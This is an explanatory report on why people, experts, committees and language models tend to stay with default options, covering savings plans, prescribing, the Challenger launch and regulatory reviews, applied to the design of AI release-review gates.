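The model helps distinguish procrastination from forgetting. A reminder should do little for someone who remembers the task and means to do it tomorrow, but making the task easier should help. In the example, the naive person would switch on Monday if the effort fell from 10 to 8. She would also do so if the default were worse, so that her loss from each day of delay rose from 2 to 2.5. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, similarly concludes that a savings plan default far from what a procrastinator wants may make her better off, because she switches sooner.

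According to the same paper, people without any present bias may wait too. The effort of switching varies from day to day, so a busy person may sensibly put off a form until a quiet afternoon. Procrastinators differ in that their plans tend to fail. When Beshears and colleagues surveyed employees of a large American company in 2001, 68% felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more in the near future, but only 3% did. Some of those who didn't follow through may have had an unexpected expense, but it's hard to believe that most did.

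Beshears and colleagues also studied an employer that first required employees to make an active decision about the retirement plan and later let them sign up whenever they liked. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher under the requirement, a level that took two and a half years to reach without it. Many of the late joiners had probably wanted to join from the start, so the delay looks more like inertia than a preference for staying out. The comparison doesn't show how much of the inertia came from present bias and how much from forgetting or a dislike of forms.

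### An experiment that separates the causes

Blumenstock and colleagues designed their experiment to find out why defaults work. They studied 949 employees of Roshan, the largest mobile phone operator in Afghanistan, which was launching a savings account linked to salaries. By lottery, half the employees started with 5% of their salary going into the account and half with nothing. A second lottery decided whether Roshan would add 50%, 25% or nothing to what an employee saved over six months. All employees could change their rate to anything between 0% and 10% by contacting human resources in person or by phone, email or text message.

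After two months, 68% of employees whose default contribution was 5% were contributing, compared with 28% of those whose default was zero. The 40-point difference was about as large as the effect of adding 50% to employees' savings. Even when offered that extra 50%, 39% of employees with a default of zero saved nothing.

Several explanations don't fit these results well. The employees knew that the researchers had assigned the starting rates at random, so they had little reason to take them as advice from their employer. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose 5%, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. Switching wasn't hard either. Forgetting seems to have played only a small part, because employees received a text message every payday showing how much had gone into savings. When Blumenstock and colleagues sent some employees an extra reminder with their current rate and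 the number to call, 6 of 224 switched.

Offering help with the decision worked better. Human resources staff tried to phone 469 randomly chosen employees to talk them through their options, and 54 of the 469 (11.5%) changed their rate. Of these 54, 47 had asked for help calculating what they would save at different rates, which suggests that working out the right rate was an obstacle. But employees chose whether to ask, and those who did may already have been closer to switching.

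Blumenstock and colleagues also measured present bias by having employees choose between real payments on different dates. Employees near the more present-biased end of the range were 9 percentage points more likely to have stayed at the default than those near the other end. How much people valued the future in general did not predict who stayed, which favors procrastination over simple impatience as the explanation. In another test, 73% accepted an immediate consultation and 79% accepted one a week later, but the difference was not statistically significant overall. It was larger among present-biased employees, though that result became uncertain once the analysis controlled for other differences between employees.

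An experiment with employees supports the view that present bias and the mental effort of comparing savings rates together explain much of the default effect, though the evidence is weaker for present bias than for effort. The measure of present bias alone accounted for only about 1% of the variation in who stayed with the default. Such measures are imprecise, which may make the role of present bias look smaller than it is. One employee's account fits this explanation closely. He had meant to change his rate in each of the six months but never found time to work out how that would affect his monthly budget.

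After the six months, Roshan stopped adding money and asked all employees to actively decide whether to keep saving. Among those who had started at zero with no added money, 34% said yes, though only 1 of the 161 people in that group had opted in during the first two pay periods. Their early inaction was therefore a poor guide to what they would choose when asked, although hearing about the account for six months may have changed some minds.

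The old default still made a difference when everyone had to choose. Across the whole company, 50% of those who had started at 5% continued, compared with 40% of those who had started at zero. Neither effort nor procrastination can directly explain this gap, because employees no longer had a default. Those who had started at 5% were also somewhat more likely to say that they could afford to save. It seems that living with a default for a while can change what people want.

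### Taking the default as advice

A default may signal what its designer thinks best. The Kansas Board of Education, for example, changed its rule in 2006 so that children would take sex education classes only if their parents opted in. A parent might reasonably guess that the board had doubts about the classes, even if it had said nothing against them.

A default acts as an *implied endorsement* only if people who favor an option are more likely to make it the default and those who face the default recognize this. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, tested the idea in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They found that a policymaker's choice of default can reveal her attitudes, and that people treat the default as the recommended option. They concluded that this explains part of the default effect.

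Treating a default as advice can be reasonable. A new employee who knows little about pensions may do well to accept a contribution rate that an expert picked for people like her. But it would be a mistake to treat a default as advice if nobody chose it on its merits, as may be the case with a form's preset option.

If people follow a default because they take it as advice, the effect should shrink when they know chance decided it. The Afghan experiment made the lottery public and still produced a 40-point effect, so implied endorsement is not necessary for a large default effect. Endorsement may matter a good deal elsewhere, because most real defaults come from an employer or a government that had reasons for its choice. Some employees in the experiment also doubted the lottery. In the final survey, 75% said they believed the added money was assigned at random, 14% did not think so and 11%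 were unsure.

Distrust should make people less likely to follow a default as a recommendation, and could even lead them to reject it. According to Decision Science News, a blog about research on decisions, work by Brown and Krishna suggests that consumers see some defaults as recommendations and others as attempts to manipulate them. A shopper who finds the most expensive warranty already in her online basket may remove it because the seller put it there. Distrust is one possible reason why fewer parents consented to the human papillomavirus vaccine when consent was the default, but the consent rates alone aren't enough to establish that.

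People may also hear conflicting advice from someone other than the person who set the default. The legal scholar Lauren Willis found that firms could systematically undermine a default that American law set for overdraft coverage on checking accounts. She also warns that the people who opt out of such defaults may be the ones who would gain most from staying. People are less likely to stay with a default when another party profits if they leave and can make leaving easy.

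### Gains, losses and the order of reasons

A default may also change how people value the options. A person's *reference point* is the situation against which she judges a change. Under *loss aversion*, a loss from that point counts for more than an equal gain. If people treat the default as their reference point, they will see switching as giving something up.

Suppose a homeowner has 18 new light bulbs. A set of ordinary bulbs costs $9, and a set of efficient ones costs $54 but saves energy. Suppose also that losses count twice as much to her as gains. If ordinary bulbs are the default, switching means losing the $45 price difference and gaining the energy savings, so she switches only if she values the savings at more than $90. If efficient bulbs are the default, switching means gaining $45 and losing the savings, so she switches only if she values the savings at less than $22.50. If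 she values them at between $22.50 and $90, she keeps whichever bulbs she has.

*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) used these bulbs and prices in the scenario that Yam and Feldman later criticized for presenting status quo bias as a default effect. In the scenario, a contractor had installed one kind of bulb and offered to replace it with the other without charging for labor. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 44% chose ordinary bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20% when efficient bulbs were installed. A second experiment, with 126 people, gave almost the same result.

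Dinner and colleagues tried to explain the effect by how people recall reasons. According to *query theory*, people think of reasons for one option and then for the other, and recalling the first set makes it harder to recall the second. People who start with the default should therefore think of more reasons to keep it. In the first experiment, people wrote down their thoughts before choosing a bulb. They tended to list more reasons for the installed bulb, and to list them earlier. Those who gave more reasons for efficient bulbs, or gave them earlier, were far less likely to choose ordinary ones.

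Preference could also explain this association, because someone who already prefers a bulb will probably think of its advantages first. In a third experiment, Dinner and colleagues therefore told people which reasons to list first. Changing the default changed the share choosing each bulb by 39 percentage points when people started with reasons for the installed bulb, and by a statistically insignificant 7 points when they started with reasons for the alternative.

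The data don't firmly support Dinner and colleagues' conclusion that reversing the order eliminated the default effect. Only 126 people took part, divided among four conditions, so the margin of error on the remaining 7-point effect is probably more than 20 points in either direction. The order of reasons may also have had an effect separate from the default's. A default effect of 23 points, about what the first two experiments found, and an independent order effect of 16 points would add up to 39 points when they worked in the same direction and leave 7 when they worked against each other. The experiment is still useful evidence that starting with the case for the alternative can offset a default, but it is less convincing as proof that defaults work by changing the order in which people think of reasons.

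In the first two experiments, people also rated whether they had chosen an option because it was easier, because the contractor seemed to want it, or because most people would choose it. Their answers mostly did not predict who kept the default. In the second experiment, people who said they chose an option because it was easier kept the default more often, but this link disappeared when the analysis included their reasons for each bulb. These ratings are a weak test of effort and implied endorsement as explanations, because people often don't know why they chose something.

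In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaires, people chose an option more often when it was the status quo, even though switching took no more work than staying. This is better evidence that status quo bias can occur without a difference in effort, and it leaves reference points and implied endorsement as the main candidate explanations.

The Afghan results are hard to reconcile with the simplest forms of loss aversion. If employees had judged their savings against the full salary they used to take home, those who started at 5% with no added money should have dropped to zero. Yet 36% stayed at 5%. Blumenstock and colleagues could not rule out a more complicated version, in which employees adopted a new reference point for both spending and saving as soon as they learned their starting rate.

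### Blame and regret

Omission bias can keep people at a default even when switching is easy. They may hold back because they would feel responsible if the change went badly. In 1990, Ritov and Baron asked subjects about hypothetical decisions to vaccinate a child when the vaccine could kill. Subjects clearly preferred not to vaccinate, even when this left the child at equal or greater risk.

In 1991, Spranca, Minsk and Baron studied the moral judgment behind such choices. In one of their stories, a tennis player named John thinks he can win a match only if his opponent is ill, and knows that the opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, the opponent picks the dressing himself and John says nothing. Of 33 subjects, 10 thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 saw no moral difference.

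At least one direct test has supported these findings. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, a replication database entry, lists a preregistered 2020 experiment that repeated part of the 1991 study with 313 people. Participants also judged harm through action as more immoral than harm through inaction and assigned more responsibility for it, with effect sizes of *d* = 0.45 or more. The experiment concerned judgments of harm, so it does not confirm the older results on vaccination choices.

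*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pools 49 results from 21 samples. The average effect was 0.45 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.77) on a scale very similar to Cohen's *d*. If judgments follow a bell curve, the average person judging a harmful act would rate it more harshly than about two-thirds of people judging an equally harmful omission. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, so the true average may be smaller.

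Omission bias was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, which limits how much of the default effect it can explain, since staying with a default is a decision. But people who expect others to judge them may avoid acting even if they see no moral difference between acting and not acting. *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences* (Liu, McKenzie and Schachner) describes how people often infer a stronger preference from someone who leaves a default than from someone who accepts it. Staying may therefore be safer for someone who doesn't want others to know what she thinks.

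Regret may also lead people to keep the default. When an action turns out badly, people can easily imagine having left things alone, and Ritov and Baron's subjects reacted more strongly when an action had caused the harm. Someone who anticipates this regret has a reason to do nothing.

Unlike inertia, omission bias should matter most when the choice could hurt someone, and it should persist even if acting takes no effort. It should largely disappear if a person has to state a choice either way, because she can't avoid responsibility by staying silent. It may also be weaker among people whose job is to act, such as lifeguards, who can expect plenty of blame if they do nothing while a swimmer drowns.

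### What strengthens and weakens each cause

In the table, "tested" means that researchers have tried the measure in one of the settings above. "Inferred" means that the measure follows from the proposed cause, but researchers haven't tested it directly in any of those settings.

| Cause | What strengthens it | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and procrastination | Complicated options and a small daily cost of delay | Help with comparing the options (tested, modest effect); a simpler form (tested); a default that is costly to keep (inferred) |
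| Implied endorsement | Trust in the person who set the default, and little knowledge of one's own | Setting the default by a public lottery (tested, but a large default effect remained); saying that the default is not a recommendation (inferred) |
| Loss aversion | Feeling that one already has the default option | Presenting the options without naming one as the current arrangement (tested in questionnaires) |
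| Order of reasons | Thinking first about the merits of the default | Listing the case for the alternative first (tested in one small experiment) |
| Omission bias | Possible harm, and more blame for acting than for doing nothing | Requiring a stated choice either way (inferred); holding people equally responsible for doing nothing (inferred) |

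## Do experts, committees and AI models also stay with the default?

Most people in the studies so far were students, employees or members of the public making decisions about their own lives. Release reviewers are specialists who decide in groups as part of their job, and their mistakes could harm many people. Studies of physicians show that defaults can change what experts do at work, although an experiment with environmental economists found no significant effect. There is less evidence on committees, and the best-documented example is a single accident. Language models, which a company could use as reviewers, also respond to defaults, and small changes in wording can make the effect much stronger or weaker.

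### Physicians and electronic prescriptions

When a physician orders a drug electronically, the software often fills in a default quantity, which she can change with a few keystrokes. Hospitals can change this default and measure how prescriptions change, so prescribing provides some of the best evidence on whether experts stay with the default.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a randomized trial of opioid painkiller prescribing at 36 clinical sites, with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. Setting a uniform default of 10 tablets for new prescriptions at some sites raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points compared with the other sites. The total amount of opioids prescribed over the next 30 days did not differ significantly between the groups, though the trial may have been too small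 to detect a difference.

Other studies of opioid defaults mostly found similar results for the initial prescription. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, a review of research on electronic prescribing, found that six of the eight studies that examined default quantities reported lower doses.

Defaults can also affect which version of a drug a physician chooses. A systematic review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, summarizes a 2015 study by Patel and colleagues of 255 physicians. At some clinics, a physician who searched for a brand-name drug saw only its generic equivalents in the results. Generic prescribing of beta blockers, which treat heart conditions, rose 10.5 percentage points more at these clinics than at control clinics (95% interval 5.8 to 15.2). The difference was 4 points for statins,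 which lower cholesterol (0.4 to 7.6), and 2.1 points for proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid (−3.7 to 8.0). The clinics were not randomly assigned. The new search results also hid the brand-name option, so part of the effect may come from the trouble of finding it.

*Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* reports a larger effect. After a health system made 90 days the default, the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. The increase was 20.3 percentage points after adjusting for the trend in prescriptions of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug. Only 29.3% of statin prescriptions had been for other lengths, so the new default changed about two-thirds of those it could have changed. Many physicians probably had no strong medical reason for the shorter prescriptions. Black patients and patients in poorer areas had been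 less likely to receive a 90-day supply, and those gaps closed after the change.

Most of these effects are smaller than the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found across studies of yes-or-no choices. But this doesn't show that physicians resist defaults better than other people, because many already chose the option before it became the default. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* found that a new default improved compliance with national guidelines where compliance had been low, but that the effect was smaller and not statistically significant where compliance was already high. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations predict the same pattern.

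Physicians may follow defaults partly because they see them as recommendations. In interviews for *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, many participants said that default doses signal what is expected and appropriate. One resident said of the hospital's record software, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic."

A physician writes many prescriptions and may spend only seconds on the number of tablets, while a release reviewer may have days to consider one model. The prescription studies are therefore a better guide to reviewers who approve a stream of small updates than to a panel considering a major launch. A release gate's default also determines what happens if nobody signs, while a physician has to sign every prescription and the default affects only what it contains.

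### An experiment with economists

Some experts seem to ignore defaults. *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option* (Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues, 2012) reports a field experiment at a large international conference on environmental economics. People registering online could pay to offset the carbon dioxide from their flights. The form randomly preselected the offset, left it unselected, or required an active choice. The default had no significant effect on whether people paid.

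Löfgren and colleagues chose experienced subjects and made switching easy. An environmental economist has little reason to take the default on a conference form as advice about carbon offsets, and may have decided long ago whether to buy them. *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces*, a paper on why defaults work, argues more generally that the effect may depend on both who sets the default and who faces it.

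The experiment doesn't show that expertise removed a default effect. No non-experts filled in the same form for comparison, so the result could be explained by how easy it was to switch or by the nature of the choice. A statistically non-significant result can also be compatible with a modest effect.

The economists and the physicians may have responded differently to defaults because the economists had already made up their minds about the specific question. A surgeon can know a great deal about pain and still have no firm view on whether a patient needs 10 tablets or 15. Similarly, a release reviewer with a borderline test result may be an expert on AI safety but have no settled view about the model under review. If so, a default could influence her despite her expertise, but this is an inference from two very different settings.

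### Executives and failing products

Stopping something may be harder once it has started. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports controlled experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to stop a new product whose launch had failed. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing.

They then tested five decision aids. Neither better information nor asking executives at launch to commit to their own rule for when to stop greatly reduced the bias. Committing them to a predetermined rule worked better, as did having a new decision maker choose whether to stop. The new decision maker was slightly more effective, but no aid removed the bias completely.

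These results mix attachment to the status quo with *escalation of commitment*, which is attachment to one's own earlier decision. An executive who stops a product may have to admit that launching it was a mistake. A new decision maker doesn't have this problem, which probably explains part of the improvement. The executives also faced an explicit choice between stopping and continuing, so the experiments do not measure what happens when people fail to answer.

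The parallel with AI is closest when a panel has approved a limited release and must decide whether to withdraw the model. If the same tendencies apply, giving the panel more test results may help less than having people who did not approve the limited release make the decision. A company could also set a rule in advance, such as withdrawing the model if more than a certain number of users report a serious failure. The experiments suggest that someone other than the panel should write this rule, though nobody tested either measure on AI reviewers.

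### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in cold weather. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, describes how the company reversed this advice.

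On paper, NASA's default was not to launch. Contractors had to certify in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready, and several levels of NASA management then had to review the certification. Thiokol's Joseph Kilminster signed for the boosters on January 9, and by the end of the main review on January 15, every part of the shuttle was certified.

From then on, the default in practice was closer to proceeding. On the afternoon of January 27, managers learned that the temperature would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. They decided to continue the countdown and asked team members to call if problems arose. If nobody had called, the launch would have gone ahead on approvals given before the forecast.

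At 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA staff in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the booster project. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature of any previous flight. The forecast was about 26°F at the planned launch time. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

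NASA's managers challenged the evidence. The engineers pointed out that the worst leak past an O-ring had occurred on the 53°F flight. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and when someone asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

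Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said that management had to decide, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers, and Kilminster returned to the call to recommend launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, so Thiokol met the formal requirement for a "go" even though people in the discussion had treated launching as the default.

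Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He realized only several days later that the burden of proof had been reversed. Boisjoly described the meeting similarly.

The reversal mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. Suppose the engineers could show only a 1 in 10 chance that a seal would fail. That would be more than enough to stop the launch if Thiokol had to prove that the boosters were safe, but not if the engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, noted that five of the seals did not fail, so the engineers could not have proved that every seal would.

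The engineers objected despite the default, which mainly affected how strong their objection had to be. Silence mattered more at higher levels of NASA. Mulloy considered the issue resolved and did not mention it to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program. Neither Aldrich nor his superior, Jesse Moore, learned of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Since they heard of no problem with the boosters, they had no reason to stop the launch. The Presidential Commission considered it highly unlikely that the decision makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

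The participants disagreed about what had happened in the teleconference. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. Hardy said the discussion was much like those at earlier flight reviews and that everyone had been free to speak. Mason said NASA's remarks had little effect on his own thinking. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' initial advice because the data "didn't hold together". The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, in order to accommodate a major customer. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly blamed the managers' private discussion.

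The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave more weight to the years before the launch, arguing that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the O-rings as normal. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, contrasts her research with the memoir of Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who criticized how some NASA and Thiokol staff had behaved after the accident. The Commission's evidence partly supports Vaughan. Mulloy had six times in a row waived a formal launch restriction imposed because of the O-rings, and his project did not record the damage as an anomaly.

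If Vaughan is right, flying with damaged O-rings had become the status quo long before the teleconference, and the engineers were proposing a change. If the Commission is right about the customer's influence, Thiokol's managers might have given in even under a procedure that kept the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. We can't tell from one accident which explanation is right, or how often committees behave this way. But the accident does show that requiring written approval at a gate is not enough to make halting the default in practice. An AI company could have the same problem if it approved a model two weeks before launch and then received a worrying test result the night before.

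### Omission bias in AI models

A company could ask a language model to read the test results and recommend whether to release a new system. Researchers have not tested how defaults affect such recommendations, but they have tested language models on moral dilemmas and economic games.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *OMIT the Action* that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave language models 13 pairs of moral dilemmas and found stronger omission bias in their answers than in people's. Lee and colleagues built a larger test with 218 pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely either waits for the driver's instruction (default halt) or will do it unless the driver stops him (default proceed). The table shows how Lee and colleagues interpreted each pair of answers.

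| The friend is waiting. Should the driver ask him to kill the deer? | The friend is about to act. Should the driver stop him? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Consistently favors killing the deer |
| No | Yes | Consistently opposes killing the deer |

A reviewer with omission bias would similarly decline to approve a model under default halt and decline to stop the same model under default proceed, so the default would determine whether the model is released.

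Across the eight models in the main experiment, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models, with GPT-4o mini at 45%. In three model families, the larger version had a lower rate than the smaller one: 30% against 55% for Gemma 3, 11% against 49% for Llama 3.1, and 17% against 27% for Qwen3.5. In a further test of five models, the rates were 6% for GPT-4o, 12% for Grok 4.3, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% for DeepSeek Chat and 25% for GLM-4.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low rate of omission bias but still answered inconsistently, choosing to act in both versions of 23% of the pairs, the highest rate of action bias in either group.

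These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary decisions. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when it took the perspectives of different moral philosophies. Across the eight main models, omission bias averaged 30% on the selected dilemmas but 17% on a random sample from the full set. A borderline release decision might resemble the selected dilemmas more than the random ones, since reasonable people could disagree about it.

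Doing nothing always meant answering "no" in the test, so a model that tended to answer "no" to any question would appear to have omission bias. Rewording half the questions so that "yes" meant leaving things alone would help separate the two. The main experiment also allowed only a one-word answer, and models may respond differently when they can reason first.

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts that asked for some reasoning. The table gives averages for the eight main models.

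| Instruction to the model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no only | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a general moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Give a tentative answer, argue for the opposite, then decide | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Give a tentative answer, imagine the default reversed, then decide | 57% | 1% | 42% |

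The last two prompts made the bias worse, though they sound like sensible ways to correct it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model whose first answer favors doing nothing may go on to justify that answer. Reasoning before answering reduced omission bias on average, but some of the reduction came from more action bias. The effects also varied between models. Stating a principle first reduced omission bias in most of them, but raised it from 49% to 90% in the smaller Llama model. A company would therefore need to test such a prompt on the model it planned to use.

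### Pre-filled answers and AI agents

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether a pre-filled number changes a language model's choice. GPT-5.1, three versions of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 played two games. In one, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool, which loses value if the group takes too many. In the other, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens to a common project, and everyone loses their contributions if the total is below 60.

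The prompt sometimes included a number already filled in as the player's choice. For each default $d$, Montero-Porras and colleagues measured

$$\text{pull} = P(d \mid d \text{ is pre-filled}) - P(d \mid \text{nothing is pre-filled}),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model answers $d$. If a model would choose 18 with a probability of 20% without a default and 70% when 18 is pre-filled, the pull is 50 points. They obtained the probabilities directly from the models, so they did not have to estimate them from repeated answers.

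The average pull was positive in both games and depended heavily on how the prompt described the default.

| How the prompt described the pre-filled number | Average pull, taking tokens | Average pull, contributing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but the player can change it | 53 points | 41 points |
| Pre-filled, and the player may keep it or choose another | 70 points | 43 points |
| Shown by default, and the player should select whatever number they prefer | 42 points | 15 points |
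| Suggested by the system, and the player should choose their preferred number | 70 points | 32 points |

One default in the first game was 26, a number that none of the game's standard strategies recommends. GPT-5.4 gave 26 a probability of 27% with the wording in the first row and 88% with the wording in the second, although both stated that it could choose another number. Qwen3.5 gave it 27% and 90% with the same two wordings, and 0% with the wording in the third row.

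Responses differed greatly between models as well as between wordings, so Montero-Porras and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that wording matters more than which model is used. Llama 3.3 almost never chose 26 under any wording, while GPT-5.1 gave it a probability of at least 92% under all four wordings. In the contribution game, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 hardly responded to defaults.

The effect was weaker when the models could choose only 0, 15 or 30. A choice between "release" and "hold" is closer to this version, so the larger figures may not apply to a release gate. The experiment also used GPT models with step-by-step reasoning turned off and included only models that reveal their answer probabilities. Still, it suggests a simple check for any company that uses a model as a reviewer. If the review form arrives with "approve" filled in, the company can run the same test results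 through a blank form and one with "hold" filled in to see whether the form affects the recommendation.

An *AI agent*, a model that uses software to carry out a task in several steps, may behave differently from a model that answers a single question. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cherep, Maes and Singh, who found that agents responded to defaults and suggestions, sometimes much more strongly than people do. But *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cautions that a bias in text answers may not carry over to an agent that works through a graphical interface. For it to carry over, the agent has to detect the default on the screen, and the default has to keep influencing the agent through several steps of planning.

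An automated reviewer can also fail to give a usable answer. In the main test by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave readable answers to both versions of 207 of the 218 dilemmas. The researchers could leave the other 11 out of their results, but a release gate has to do something when it receives an unreadable answer. If the software continues with the launch, the gate's default in those cases is to proceed, whatever the written policy requires.

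## What happens at official reviews when silence means yes, or means no?

Several official reviews work much like a release gate. A company or government department wants to go ahead with something, a reviewer has a limited time to stop it, and the law determines what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Unlike most experiments on defaults, these reviews involve decisions with serious consequences, and they have left decades of records. But the records are harder to interpret than experimental results because the reviews differ in much more than their defaults.

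The table gives the formal default at each review, before and after any major change in the rules.

| Review | If nobody acts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| First trials of a new drug in people (US) | The trial may begin after 30 days | The drug regulator |
| Major arms sales (US) | The sale may go ahead after 30 days, or 15 for close allies | Congress, over a presidential veto if necessary |
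| New chemicals before 2016 (US) | Production may begin after 90 days | The environmental regulator |
| New chemicals since 2016 (US) | Production waits | The environmental regulator |
| Trade rulings before 1995 | Member countries adopt the ruling | Any one country |
| Trade rulings since 1995 | Member countries adopt the ruling | All countries together or, since late 2019, a country that appeals |
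| Sale of a new drug (US) | The drug stays off the market | The drug regulator |

### Drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency has 30 days to check that the trial would not expose participants to unreasonable risk, as the FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* explains. If it does nothing in that time, the trial may begin. To stop it, the agency must impose a *clinical hold*, which the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way.

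In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug center received 1,410 first-time applications and put 125 (8.9%) on hold within the 30-day review period. The most common reasons concerned the drug's chemistry and manufacture. More than half of the held applications became active within a year, so at most 62 of the 1,410 (about 4%) remained stopped for more than a year.

A reviewer's private doubt is not enough for a hold. The FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2018) requires reviewers to determine whether the drug or the proposed trial meets the criteria for one. The company bears most of the burden of a hold. According to *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), an article on a US National Institutes of Health website, a hold can greatly lengthen a drug's development and make it more expensive, which is especially hard on small firms.

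Once the FDA imposes a hold, the default reverses. The company sends a response, and the agency aims to answer within another 30 days. Under FDA guidance, the trial may not start until the agency tells the company it may proceed, even if that answer is late. A single objection therefore changes the meaning of the reviewer's later silence from yes to no, so the reviewer doesn't have to object again each month to keep a dangerous trial from starting. A release gate could work the same way, letting a model through by default until any reviewer objects and blocking it by default after that.

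The share of applications put on hold can change a lot while the default stays the same. For biological products, which include vaccines and gene therapies, the FDA put 26% of applications on hold in fiscal year 2021, 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% in the first three quarters of 2024. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported these figures from Joneckis, an FDA official. He attributed the decline to changes in how the agency imposes holds, earlier contact with companies and better training for reviewers.

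The rate fell by about 18 percentage points, close to the size of many default effects in experiments, even though silence meant the same thing throughout. Better applications may explain some of the fall, since early contact lets a company fix a problem before it files. Reviewers may also have become less willing to impose holds. We can't tell from the rates alone how much each contributed, or whether the trials that went ahead were any safer.

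### Arms sales

US law gives Congress a chance to object to major arms sales to other countries after the president has decided to sell. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024), the president must formally notify Congress 30 days before concluding a sale of major equipment worth $14 million or more. For NATO members and a few other allies, the notice period is 15 days and the threshold is higher. The president may go ahead unless Congress passes a law against the sale within the notice period. The period keeps running during recesses, so Congress can consent by silence even when it is not in session.

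Objecting is much harder here than at the FDA. Both houses must pass a joint resolution of disapproval, and the president, who wants the sale, can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, so 34 of the 100 senators are enough to sustain it. The law makes it easier to get a vote in the Senate. If the responsible committee has not reported on a resolution within 10 days, a senator can move to remove it from the committee, and the rules limit debate. The House has no equivalent procedure for getting a resolution out of committee.

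Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) counts 172 concurrent resolutions and 102 joint resolutions of disapproval since 1974. Only one became law. It concerned arms for Jordan in 1985 and led President Reagan to postpone the sale. These numbers don't give a rate of objection per sale, because several resolutions often targeted the same sale. Members introduced six against selling C-130 aircraft to Egypt in two weeks of 1976, and senators introduced about 60 resolutions on one day in September 1976.

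A 1986 rule change helps separate the effect of legal power from the effect of silence. Under the original 1974 law, Congress could block an arms sale with a *concurrent resolution*, which needs a majority in both houses but no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case unrelated to weapons, that Congress could not use such vetoes. Congress amended the arms law in February 1986 to require a joint resolution. Silence meant consent under both rules, but an effective objection now needed far more votes.

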